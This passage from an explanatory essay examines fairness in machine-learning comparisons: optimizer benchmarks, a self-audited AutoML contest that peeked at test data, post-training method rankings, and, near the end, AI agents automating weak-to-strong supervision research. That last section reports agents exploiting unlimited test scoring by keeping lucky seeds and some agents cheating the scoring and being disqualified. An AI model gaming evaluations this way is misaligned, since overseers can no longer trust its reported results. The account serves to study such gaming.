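| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.11 |

Muon falls from second place to last when we count time instead of data, but the time factor alone makes it look worse than it was. The researchers also estimated a factor for model size, and in the time-based calculation, Muon performed as if its models were 22% larger. Soap's size factor hardly changed, so the method's drop from 2.57 to 1.44 is a cleaner measure of the effect of its slower steps. Volkova and colleagues warn that the time factors depend heavily on the hardware and the code.

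### A 60-second contest that took 120 seconds

A time limit equalizes computing time only if it is enforced. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, audited their own AutoML system, Orcetra. AutoML software takes a table of data, tries many models and settings, and returns the best one it finds. Orcetra is a simple random search, yet it seemed to beat two established systems, FLAML and AutoGluon. On 513 public datasets, with a nominal limit of 60 seconds each, Orcetra had the best score on 57.1%, compared with 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML. The rest were ties. The p-value for Orcetra's wins over FLAML was below 10⁻⁴⁵.

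Orcetra had two unfair advantages. It checked the time before starting each model but never stopped one already running, so it used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, while FLAML used 70 and AutoGluon 62. It also scored every candidate on the test set and reported the highest score, whereas the other systems chose their models using only the training data and used the test set once.

Zhang and Zhao made the difference in time worse by processing four datasets at once on one machine, with every program trying to use all the processors. As a result, FLAML and AutoGluon tried fewer models, while Orcetra took longer.

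This also produced a false improvement. After adding a feature that combines several models, Zhang and Zhao repeated the comparison on the 131 datasets with numerical targets, and Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91. But Orcetra never selected a combined model, and its own scores were identical in both runs on 117 of the datasets. The rivals had done worse because the machine was busier during the second run.

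In the corrected comparison, Zhang and Zhao gave each program an equal share of the processors and stopped Orcetra's search from outside the program if it ran too long. Orcetra now selected its model on validation data, retrained it on all the training data and scored it once on the test set. The comparison used a random subset of 143 datasets.

| | Original contest, same datasets | Corrected contest |
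|---|---|---|
| Orcetra | 59.4% | 34.3% |
| AutoGluon | 19.6% | 27.3% |
| FLAML | 11.2% | 28.0% |
| Ties | 9.8% | 10.5% |

Orcetra still won slightly more often than either rival, but neither difference was significant. It beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62.

To separate the two causes, Zhang and Zhao recorded each candidate's validation and test scores during the same search, so they could calculate Orcetra's win rate when choosing by either score. On the 104 datasets with these records, Orcetra won 37.5% when choosing by test score and 32.7% when choosing by validation score, a difference of 4.8 percentage points, or five datasets. Retraining the chosen model on all the training data then raised the win rate to 40.4%.

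The total drop was 25.1 points, so about 20 points remain. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of them to unequal computing time, but they inferred this by elimination and didn't measure it. Their earlier 30-second contest, which they ran one dataset at a time, doesn't fit this explanation well, because Orcetra and FLAML used about the same median time and Orcetra still won on 78.4% of datasets. Peeking may have helped Orcetra more in the original contests, because it probably tried more models per dataset than its median of 16 in the corrected one.

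Even so, computing time probably explains most of the drop at 60 seconds. When each method had an equal share of the machine, Orcetra won only 37.5% of datasets even with peeking, far below its original win rate.

Zhang and Zhao recommend that anyone publishing a comparison under a time limit report how long each program actually ran and enforce the limit from outside the program. These two steps would have exposed the problem with little effort. Their own correction wasn't perfect, since Orcetra still used a median of 72 seconds.

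### The worst case was five times too high

Before the corrected contest, Zhang and Zhao estimated how much peeking could have inflated Orcetra's scores. They used the same approximation as Hjort and assumed that all *K* candidates were equally good:

upper bound on the inflation ≈ σ √(2 ln *K*)

Here σ is the standard error of one candidate's score. A typical dataset had 6,000 test items and an accuracy of about 75%, which gives a σ of 0.56 points. With 40 candidates, the square root is 2.72, so the inflation could be as high as 1.5 points. When the bound was calculated separately for each dataset, its typical value was 1.30 points. The average inflation measured later was 0.27 points, about a fifth of that typical bound.

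The main reason is that all the candidates answer the same test items, so only luck on items where they disagree can affect the choice. For example, if two equally good models disagree on 5% of 6,000 items, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 0.29 points. With separate test sets, the standard error would be 0.79 points.

Part of the difference comes from the formula and the number of candidates. Using 16 candidates instead of 40, and the exact multiple for a bell curve instead of the approximation, lowers the typical estimate from 1.30 to about 0.85 points. The baselines also differ slightly, because the bound compares the highest score with the average candidate, while the measurement compares it with the candidate that validation data would have picked, which is usually better than average.

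The bound is useful for checking a result, because peeking alone is unlikely to explain a lead much larger than the bound. But it's a poor correction. On 78% of the classification datasets, the gap between Orcetra and its best rival was smaller than the bound, so someone who assumed the worst case could have blamed the whole result on peeking, fixed only that, and left the larger problem in place.

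Peeking made no difference on two-thirds of the classification datasets but raised scores by as much as 3.25 points on the others. Although the average gain was small, Orcetra's median lead over its best rival had been only 0.10 points, so even slight inflation could turn a loss into a win.

### AlgoPerf measures the time to a fixed result

AlgoPerf, the contest with separate rules for tuned and self-tuning algorithms, measures wall-clock time on fixed hardware. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) explain in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* that its designers didn't count steps because entrants can define a step however they like, and because a step count doesn't reward an algorithm for using idle processor time or needing less memory.

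Everyone has to use the same hardware because faster chips would otherwise decide the result. MLCommons, the organization behind AlgoPerf, also runs the MLPerf Training benchmark. Its *Benchmark Suite Results* describes that benchmark as measuring how fast whole *systems* reach a target quality. This is useful to someone buying a system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm.

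AlgoPerf also needs a rule for when training is finished. Dahl and colleagues show two runs of the same image-recognition model whose error curves cross several times, so which run is ahead depends on when we compare them. AlgoPerf therefore sets a target for each task and measures how long the model takes to reach it. To set the targets, the designers tuned four popular optimizers with 200 trials each and repeated the best configuration 20 times with new seeds. They took the median result so that a lucky run wouldn't set the target.

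In the contest with tuning, entrants submit a range of settings along with their algorithm and must use the same range for every task. Only the fastest of the five trials counts, as if the user had five machines in parallel, so the score leaves out the computing time used by the other four. The organizers repeat this with five seeds and take the median.

An entry's overall score depends on how close its time is to the fastest entry's time on each task. For every factor τ from 1 up to a limit, the organizers calculate the share of tasks on which the entry reached the target within τ times the fastest time. The score is the average of these shares, so an entry that is fastest on every task scores 1. An entry that misses a target gets no credit for that task.

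The first competition had 18 entries from ten teams and eight scored tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. Kasimbeg and colleagues report that Distributed Shampoo, which won the contest with tuning, was about 28% faster on average than the tuned baseline. It was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks and won because it was reliable on most of them. Schedule-Free AdamW, which won the self-tuning contest, was about 8% faster than that contest's baseline. It was also about 10% faster than the tuned baseline on the seven tasks that both completed, while using one machine instead of five.

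These average speed-ups are rough, because the researchers counted a missed target as if the algorithm had reached it just after the time limit. Scoring all the entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight processors each, which is more than five years on one such machine.

### The 2026 round

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report a new self-tuning round with 13 entries, newer hardware and a ninth task, language modelling. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching the target on six of the nine tasks. The researchers also recalculated the ranking by counting steps, and by making every target 10% easier. These are five of the entries (PyTorch and JAX are programming frameworks):

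| Entry | Official rank (time) | Rank by steps | Rank by time with easier targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, equivalent to AdamW (PyTorch) | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 12 | 11 | 2 |

Ranking entries by steps instead of time moved none of them by more than one place. But this probably understates the difference between the two measures, because an entry that ran out of time still got no credit, even if it would have needed few steps.

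Easier targets changed the order much more. AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a long-term memory of past steps to AdamW, rose from 12th place to second because it had narrowly missed several targets. An all-or-nothing target suits someone who needs that exact level of performance, but it gives no credit to a method that comes close. The 10% change also eased some targets more than others. The baseline reached the easier target in about 5% of its original time on one task and about 75% on another.

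The second-place entry was officially an AdEMAMix entry, but it was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. It introduced AdEMAMix's long-term memory gradually over 500,000 steps, while the tasks lasted at most about 113,000, so the memory never had a real effect. Counting wins by entry name would therefore have credited AdEMAMix with AdamW's result.

Wall-clock time also depends on how well someone wrote the code. Muon's JAX entry scored 0.28 and came tenth, while its PyTorch entry scored 0.42 and came sixth. Some of the difference came from dividing Muon's extra arithmetic among the processors, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the settings. Better settings added 0.11.

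To measure the value of tuning, Kasimbeg and colleagues ran four optimizers with 100 settings each on all nine tasks. The scores below are the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the tasks, so higher is better. For runs that missed the target, they estimated the time by extending the training curve.

| Optimizer | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
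|---|---|---|
| NAdamW (a close relative of AdamW) | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon is clearly better than NAdamW if you can tune for each task, but slightly worse if you want one setting for everything. DiLoCo had the highest expected score with five trials or fewer, and only 1% of its settings did badly, compared with 70% for NAdamW. But the researchers searched only about a threefold range of learning rates for DiLoCo and a 500-fold range for NAdamW, so DiLoCo may seem easy to tune largely because its search was narrower.

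### Compare methods at several sizes

AlgoPerf fixes the model for each task, so its results don't show whether an algorithm would keep its lead on a larger model. Even small changes to a model can reverse a ranking. Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier with AdamW and with Nesterov, an older optimizer, and Nesterov had the lower error, 3.8% against 4.1%. After a small change to one block of the network, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's rose only to 4.2%. Increasing the learning rate gradually at the start of training brought Nesterov's error back to 3.8%.

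The best settings also change as models grow. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues trained language models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the size of the network, Muon, Soap and Shampoo kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times over AdamW at every size. When they reused the small model's settings, the speed-up quickly disappeared. If an optimizer's advantage seems to fade as models grow, poor tuning may be the cause.

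Small errors in tuning matter because a language model's loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues use an estimate in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A 2% difference in loss then corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute (2%/0.05), so slightly poor settings can hide a real speed-up or create a false one.

Even with perfect tuning, one method can improve faster than another as compute grows. Suppose these formulas give the loss of two methods at compute *C*, measured in multiples of a small test run:

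loss of method R = *C*^(−0.05)

loss of method S = 1.03 × *C*^(−0.06)

At *C* = 1, S has a 3% higher loss, and R could match it with 55% of the compute. The curves cross at *C* = 1.03^100, or about 19. At *C* = 1,000, S needs only about half as much compute as R for the same loss. A comparison at the smallest size would be correct and still point a large project to the wrong method. (Rankings of post-training methods can reverse with size too.)

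The remedy is to train models at several compute budgets and fit a curve for each method. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to comparing model designs in particle physics, describes a simple way to do this, which is to plot the loss of every run against the compute used so far and take the lowest loss any run reached at each budget. Each method can then use its best model size for the budget, which can differ between methods. Qiu and colleagues found that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was 9.6 for Adam and 7.4 for Muon, so giving both the same model size and data would put at least one at a slight disadvantage.

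The result is often a compute multiplier, which *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) defines as the factor by which one method reduces the compute needed to match another. A multiplier of 2 means the method needs half the compute. The study compared ways of choosing training text, using 53 models for each dataset and compute budgets spanning a thousandfold range. It used benchmark scores instead of training loss because easy text gives a low loss whether or not the model learns anything useful from it.

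Such curves are easy to over-interpret. In the example, if S's exponent were −0.055 instead of −0.06, the curves would cross at about 370 times the smallest budget instead of 19 times. Volkova and colleagues found that exponents are hard to estimate this precisely. They fitted a separate curve for each optimizer, with terms for model size and data, then refitted it, leaving out one run at a time. The estimates changed a lot even though the curves still matched the runs about equally well.

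Giving all the optimizers the same exponents and estimating only the size and data factors separately produced more stable results. It also more than halved the error in predicting the loss of 1.5-billion-parameter models from models below 1 billion. But sharing exponents assumes that an optimizer's data factor is the same at every size, so the fit can't detect an advantage that grows or shrinks with model size. To check for one, a team can leave its largest runs out of the fit and see whether their predicted loss is too high for one method and too low for another.

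## Preference and reinforcement learning methods compared under equal conditions

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into a useful assistant or problem solver. Researchers have proposed dozens of post-training methods, and most are variations on four of them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good answers by raising the probability of each token in those answers. People can write the answers, but for reasoning tasks a stronger model often generates them.

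With PPO (proximal policy optimization), the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. A reward model trained on human preferences can supply the scores, or a program can check the answers to mathematics and coding problems. A separate model, the critic, predicts the score partway through the answer. Training makes tokens more likely if they lead to a better score than the critic predicted, within limits that keep each update small.

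GRPO (group relative policy optimization) needs no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage determines whether it becomes more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

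DPO (direct preference optimization) needs neither fresh answers nor a reward model. It learns from stored pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected:

loss = −log σ( β × (gain of the preferred answer − gain of the rejected answer) )

An answer's gain is the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since training started. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a hyperparameter. The loss falls as the preferred answer's gain increases relative to the rejected answer's.

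### Does PPO beat its simpler rivals?

*Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, reported that it beat PPO at summarizing posts. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, gives the win rates as about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. In 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues' *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* and Ivison, Wang and colleagues' *Unpacking DPO and PPO* both found that PPO performed better.

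A similar disagreement about PPO and GRPO followed the release of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained it with GRPO but did not publish the training data, so many teams tried to reproduce it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) surveys the results. One team reported that VAPO, an extension of PPO, outperforms methods without a critic on long reasoning problems. Others modified GRPO. Among other changes, DAPO skips questions that the model always or never gets right. Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards and by the length of the answer.

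The replications can't settle the question because they differ in too many other ways. Of the 15 in the survey's overview, five used plain GRPO, three used plain PPO, and seven used something else. Five of the 15 started from Qwen2.5-32B, but they used three different combinations of rewards. The two of these with known data sizes trained on 17,000 and 129,000 problems.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes every named variant of GRPO as the original with one or two of five parts changed. A fair test of a variant would change those parts and keep everything else the same.

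### Li's 240 runs

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared training methods using the same software, optimizer and evaluation for all of them. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The roughly 240 runs cost about $700 in computing.

These are the scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, in percent. IPO, KTO and SimPO are related to DPO, and SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

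| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO had the lowest score of these methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the highest at 7 billion. Li slightly exaggerates in calling this a complete reversal, since IPO stayed ahead of KTO. One GRPO variant scored even lower than SimPO at the smaller size, but its training had broken down. SGRPO, the best method at 1.5 billion parameters, is missing from the larger sizes because it needed too many processors. Even at 1.5 billion, it used about 12 times as much processor time as SFT.

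Li also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times per method. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

Li also tested the models trained on GSM8K on a set of harder competition problems, MATH. The gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K and 0.54 points on MATH. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training.

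### SimPO ran with the wrong settings

Sharing one setup makes a comparison controlled, but it doesn't give each method equal tuning. Li reports using each variant's published default settings, yet the paper's own list of hyperparameters contradicts this for SimPO. SimPO's loss is:

loss = −log σ( β × (average log-probability of the preferred answer − that of the rejected answer) − γ )

γ is the target margin of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Dividing it by β gives the target difference in average log-probability per token.

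| Source of the settings | β | γ | Target difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO's authors, for four models | 2.0–2.5 | 0.3–1.6 | 0.12–0.8 |
| A separate tuning study | 1.0–1.5 | about 1.2 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Li | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The first row comes from *SimPO* (2024) and the second from *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024). A target difference of 0.8 means training the model to make the preferred answer's tokens about 2.2 times as likely, on average, as the rejected answer's. Li's target of 5 means making them about 148 times as likely.

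With a small β, pairs that the model already gets right also keep more of their influence on training. With Li's settings, a pair that the model separates by 1 has 96% of the influence of a pair it doesn't separate at all. With the settings that *SimPO* used for Mistral-Base, one of its models, the figure is 48%. *ξ-DPO* (2026) likewise finds that SimPO's results are highly sensitive to β.

SimPO's low scores on the small models are therefore poor evidence against a properly tuned SimPO. Better settings still might not make it competitive on this task, because the SimPO paper also reports that preference methods generally lower GSM8K scores.

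The SimPO paper's comparison may have favoured SimPO. The paper tuned every method and reported that SimPO led the best rival by 3.6 to 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers. But it listed 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only three values of β for DPO, with four learning rates for each method. If every combination was tried, SimPO had 48 trials and DPO had 12. If both methods' scores followed the same normal distribution, the best of 48 would on average be about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the best of 12.

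### Right answers in the wrong format

Li's main scores count an answer only if it follows a required format. A looser rule extracts the final number from whatever the model wrote, and it changes the results considerably:

| Model | Strict score | Looser score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, before post-training | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3 billion, SFT (original run) | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3 billion, DPO (original run) | 16.5 | 42.9 |
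| 7 billion, SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7 billion, KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7 billion, IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7 billion, DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7 billion, SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3 billion parameters, SFT seems to help under the strict rule but lowers the model's score by 19 points under the looser one. At 7 billion, SimPO falls from first place to fourth.

The looser scores have faults too. A looser rule should accept everything the strict one accepts, so SimPO's drop under the looser rule suggests the program sometimes extracted the wrong number. If we give each method the higher of its two scores, SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points at 7 billion parameters, but the standard error of a single score is about 1 point, so the two are practically tied.

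The change in SFT's rank is more robust because it appears whichever rule we use. Among the five methods that don't generate new answers during training, SFT ranked first at 1.5 billion parameters and last at 7 billion.

Model size may not be the cause, however. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but trained the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Li also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA to check whether this mattered, and found almost no difference. But the full-training and LoRA runs had exactly the same scores for SFT (18.04%) and SimPO (6.90%), which would be a surprising coincidence for such different procedures. A run also took about 330 minutes at 7 billion parameters, compared with 12 at 3 billion, so something besides size and LoRA may have differed.

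All the runs used a learning rate of 0.000001. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with a smaller model, LoRA worked best at rates at least 200 times higher. SFT's gain of only 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters could therefore be due to too little training.

### "No significant winner" leaves room for real gains

ORPO, the best of the 19 alternatives, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO. The difference had a p-value of 0.013, which is not significant at the corrected threshold of 0.0026. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 7 points. After correction for 19 comparisons, it runs from about −2 to 10, so the data are compatible with no gain or a large one.

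With the corrected threshold, an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain would require about 150 runs per method, not the five that Li states. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so five runs per method would be enough only for gains of at least 5.5 points.

The measured variation between seeds is doubtful. A software fault fed the data to the models in the same order whatever the seed, and for 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss. Yet Li reports test scores that vary between seeds for every method, even though identically trained models should get the same score if they always pick the most likely next token.

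After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods three times each at 1.5 billion parameters. The standard deviation of DPO's scores was now only 0.6 points. If that is closer to the true variation between runs, ORPO's lead would easily pass the corrected threshold. IPO's lowest score (52.0) was 2.4 points above DPO's highest (49.6). The two methods differ only in their loss function, so this gap is hard to reconcile with Li's estimate that the choice of loss function changes scores by about 1 point.

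The order of the five methods on MATH is probably noise, because with 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The small spread shows that the differences on GSM8K didn't carry over to a harder test. But none of the models were trained on competition problems, and the methods could still differ if the models were trained on harder problems.

### Baselines that were too low

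For reasoning models, errors in the baseline have often been larger than the gains in dispute. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* retests published models, using the same software for all and tuning settings such as the sampling temperature for each. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did a similar test in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The table shows AIME 2024 scores for three models trained with reinforcement learning from the same small DeepSeek model.

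| Model | Originally reported | *A Sober Look* | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7 | – |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

In Tu and colleagues' test, Open-RS3's advantage over its starting model almost disappeared. Other results were similar to those reported. For example, DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model scored 51.6, compared with a reported 50.0. Tu and colleagues caution that some of the differences come from how the original papers calculated their scores.

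*A Sober Look* concludes that DeepScaleR was the only one of these reinforcement learning models with robust gains across benchmarks. FastCuRL, for example, improved much less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. I think the evidence for this distinction is weak, because DeepScaleR scored higher than FastCuRL on three of the six benchmarks and lower on the other three.

Reinforcement learning helped much more when the starting model had not already learned reasoning from a stronger model. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3% to 79.4%. The model's developers had reached 82.9% with their own post-training.

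The same starting score was the main issue in a dispute about "Spurious Rewards", a paper that reported large gains from rewarding a model at random. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined it and six other popular papers in *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. "Spurious Rewards" put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 49% before training, rather than 64.3%, and reported gains of 21.4 points with random rewards and 28.8 with correct ones. If the baseline was the only error, the actual gains were about 6 and 13.5 points.

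A commenter pointed out that a better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores as well, which would leave the gains intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models needed retesting but said that, as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released them. Their audit therefore shows the evidence for the claimed gains was weak, but it doesn't establish how large the true gains were.

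Memorized test problems make Qwen models a risky choice for such studies. Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, and it still produced the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a small Llama model. On truncated problems from AIME 2025, which came out after the Qwen model, it produced no right answers. Part of this drop is due to difficulty, since the model solves only about 9% of the full AIME 2025 problems.

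Training software can also weaken a baseline. Several recent methods mix SFT with reinforcement learning and reportedly beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of this advantage to two bugs in widely used programs for SFT. In the more serious one, when the software processed a batch of examples in several pieces, only the first piece affected the model's weights. The new methods ran on different software, so this bug affected only their baselines.

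Fixing both bugs raised the average SFT score from 48.3% to 54.0%. With these fixes, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for SRFT, the best mixed method. Another SFT baseline, the one in SRFT's own paper, was weak because of poor settings. Raising the learning rate tenfold and halving the batch size improved it by 5.5 points.

The comparison with the mixed methods isn't perfectly equal either, because Limozin and colleagues retrained only two of the five, once each, and used published scores for the other three. Both retrained methods scored lower than their published results. SRFT also scored higher than the corrected baseline on tests outside mathematics (62.5% against 59.9%). Still, the corrected SFT model beat several of the mixed methods on mathematics even before any reinforcement learning.

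### One lucky run

Even with fixed baselines, results vary between training runs, and testing one released model many times can't reveal that variation. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compares Dr. GRPO with a new variant called Sign and gives the GSM8K score of every run. Sign's five runs scored 93.6, 84.1, 84.6, 82.6 and 84.2, while seven runs of Dr. GRPO all scored between 80.9 and 82.2.

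A paper reporting only seed 42, which both methods used, would have shown Sign leading Dr. GRPO by 11.5 points. Sign's average lead is 4.1 points, or 2.2 without its exceptional run. Sign may therefore be better on this test, but it averaged 3 points lower than Dr. GRPO on MATH-500.

In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (2026), one GRPO model seemed to beat a supervised baseline at operating websites. When the researchers retrained it with six seeds, it averaged 49.7%, against 49.1% for the baseline.

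Sometimes the variation comes from how consistently a model follows the required answer format. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% for three copies of a 35-billion-parameter model trained with different seeds. The weakest copy omitted the required answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

Other training setups are much more stable. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to coding problems and reports a standard deviation between seeds of at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

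### Which conclusions survive

The best-supported conclusion is that reinforcement learning can teach a model more than SFT on the model's own correct answers. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which generates answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with SFT. This removes the advantage that SFT has in many other comparisons, where it learns from a stronger model's answers. With the same problems, three seeds and a tuned baseline, GRPO was 8 to 11 points more accurate. Its lead was about as large when it generated no more answers than the baseline.

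The claim that most alternatives to DPO don't clearly improve on it also holds up fairly well. Li found this without tuning each method, and the SimPO paper reported much the same for many DPO variants after tuning them all. DPO is therefore a sensible default, but some alternatives may be a few points better. SimPO's ranking remains unsettled. Rankings from small models don't reliably predict rankings for larger ones, although we can't yet say how much of the change in Li's study came from model size.

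*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with its variant VEPO at two model sizes, using the same three seeds for both methods. VEPO scored higher in all six comparisons, by 1.9 to 2.4 points. This is good evidence that the improvement is real in that setup, though VEPO's developers ran the comparison, and a gain this small could depend on how well they tuned GRPO.

I wouldn't draw any general conclusion about PPO and GRPO from the DeepSeek-R1 replications or from Li, who didn't test PPO. Tuning could easily determine which method scores higher. GRPO, for example, often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) finds that neither raising nor lowering this penalty is always better. A convincing test would give both methods the same starting model, problems and rewards, tune each one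 separately, and then retrain each with its best settings and new seeds.

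## Safety research by AI agents that make hundreds of attempts

AI agents can now propose a training method, write the code, train a model and read its score without help, so one team can make as many attempts as a busy leaderboard has entries. With 150 independent attempts and scores that follow a bell curve, the number of attempts alone would put the best score, on average, 2.65 standard deviations above the mean.

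Two studies from 2026, both partly from Anthropic's fellowship program, used such agents to search for training methods that make AI systems safer. They give good evidence that the agents found useful methods, but much weaker evidence that agents do better research than people or that one technique is better than another.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

The first study is about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the examples used to train a stronger one. This is a small-scale version of a problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Ideally, the strong model learns the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

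Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague research direction, and they shared their results and code. The agents' search cost about $18,000.

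The agents put in more hours than the people. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would spend 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

### Unlimited scoring

The agents could have their predictions scored as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made their test set a validation set, with the risks of any reused test set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many different seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Because the gain came from selecting lucky seeds, following the recipe once would not reproduce it.

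PGR makes luck look larger because it divides by the gap between teacher and ceiling. In the example above, the gap is 20 points, so one lucky point of accuracy adds 0.05. On a test with 1,000 items, the best of 1,000 equally good models would gain about 4.4 points from luck, which would add 0.22 to PGR. That is nearly as much as the two researchers achieved in a week, but far less than the 0.74 by which the agents beat them.

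Simple luck of this kind therefore can't explain the agents' lead. But agents that build on earlier scores can gain more than independent attempts would, and these agents also found ways to cheat the scoring. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers disqualified the entries they caught cheating. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Testing the ideas on data not used in the search was a better check.

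### Two ideas on new data and one in production

The researchers applied two ideas from the chat task to mathematics and coding, where the models had to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers could retune the hyperparameters but not change the methods. The agents' best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about twice the human baseline. The second idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on coding. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to its heavy reliance on the strong model's own untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

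Luck on the chat test therefore does not fully explain the best idea's success. The idea's exact scores on the new tasks are less certain, because retuning is another small search.

The researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which answers are more helpful. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. Because they picked the best configuration, the measured gain is probably higher than the true gain.

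The idea is to estimate which of the teacher's labels are likely to be wrong and correct them with the strong model's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences badly, because they made the model choose between A and B in a single token and did not try letting it reason first. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that the idea fails on large models, but there is no evidence yet that it works on them.

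Anthropic's summary calls the idea in this trial the agents' most effective method. But according to the full report, it had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below the winner's 0.97, so the result is little evidence of how the winner would do in production.

### Ten alignment failures

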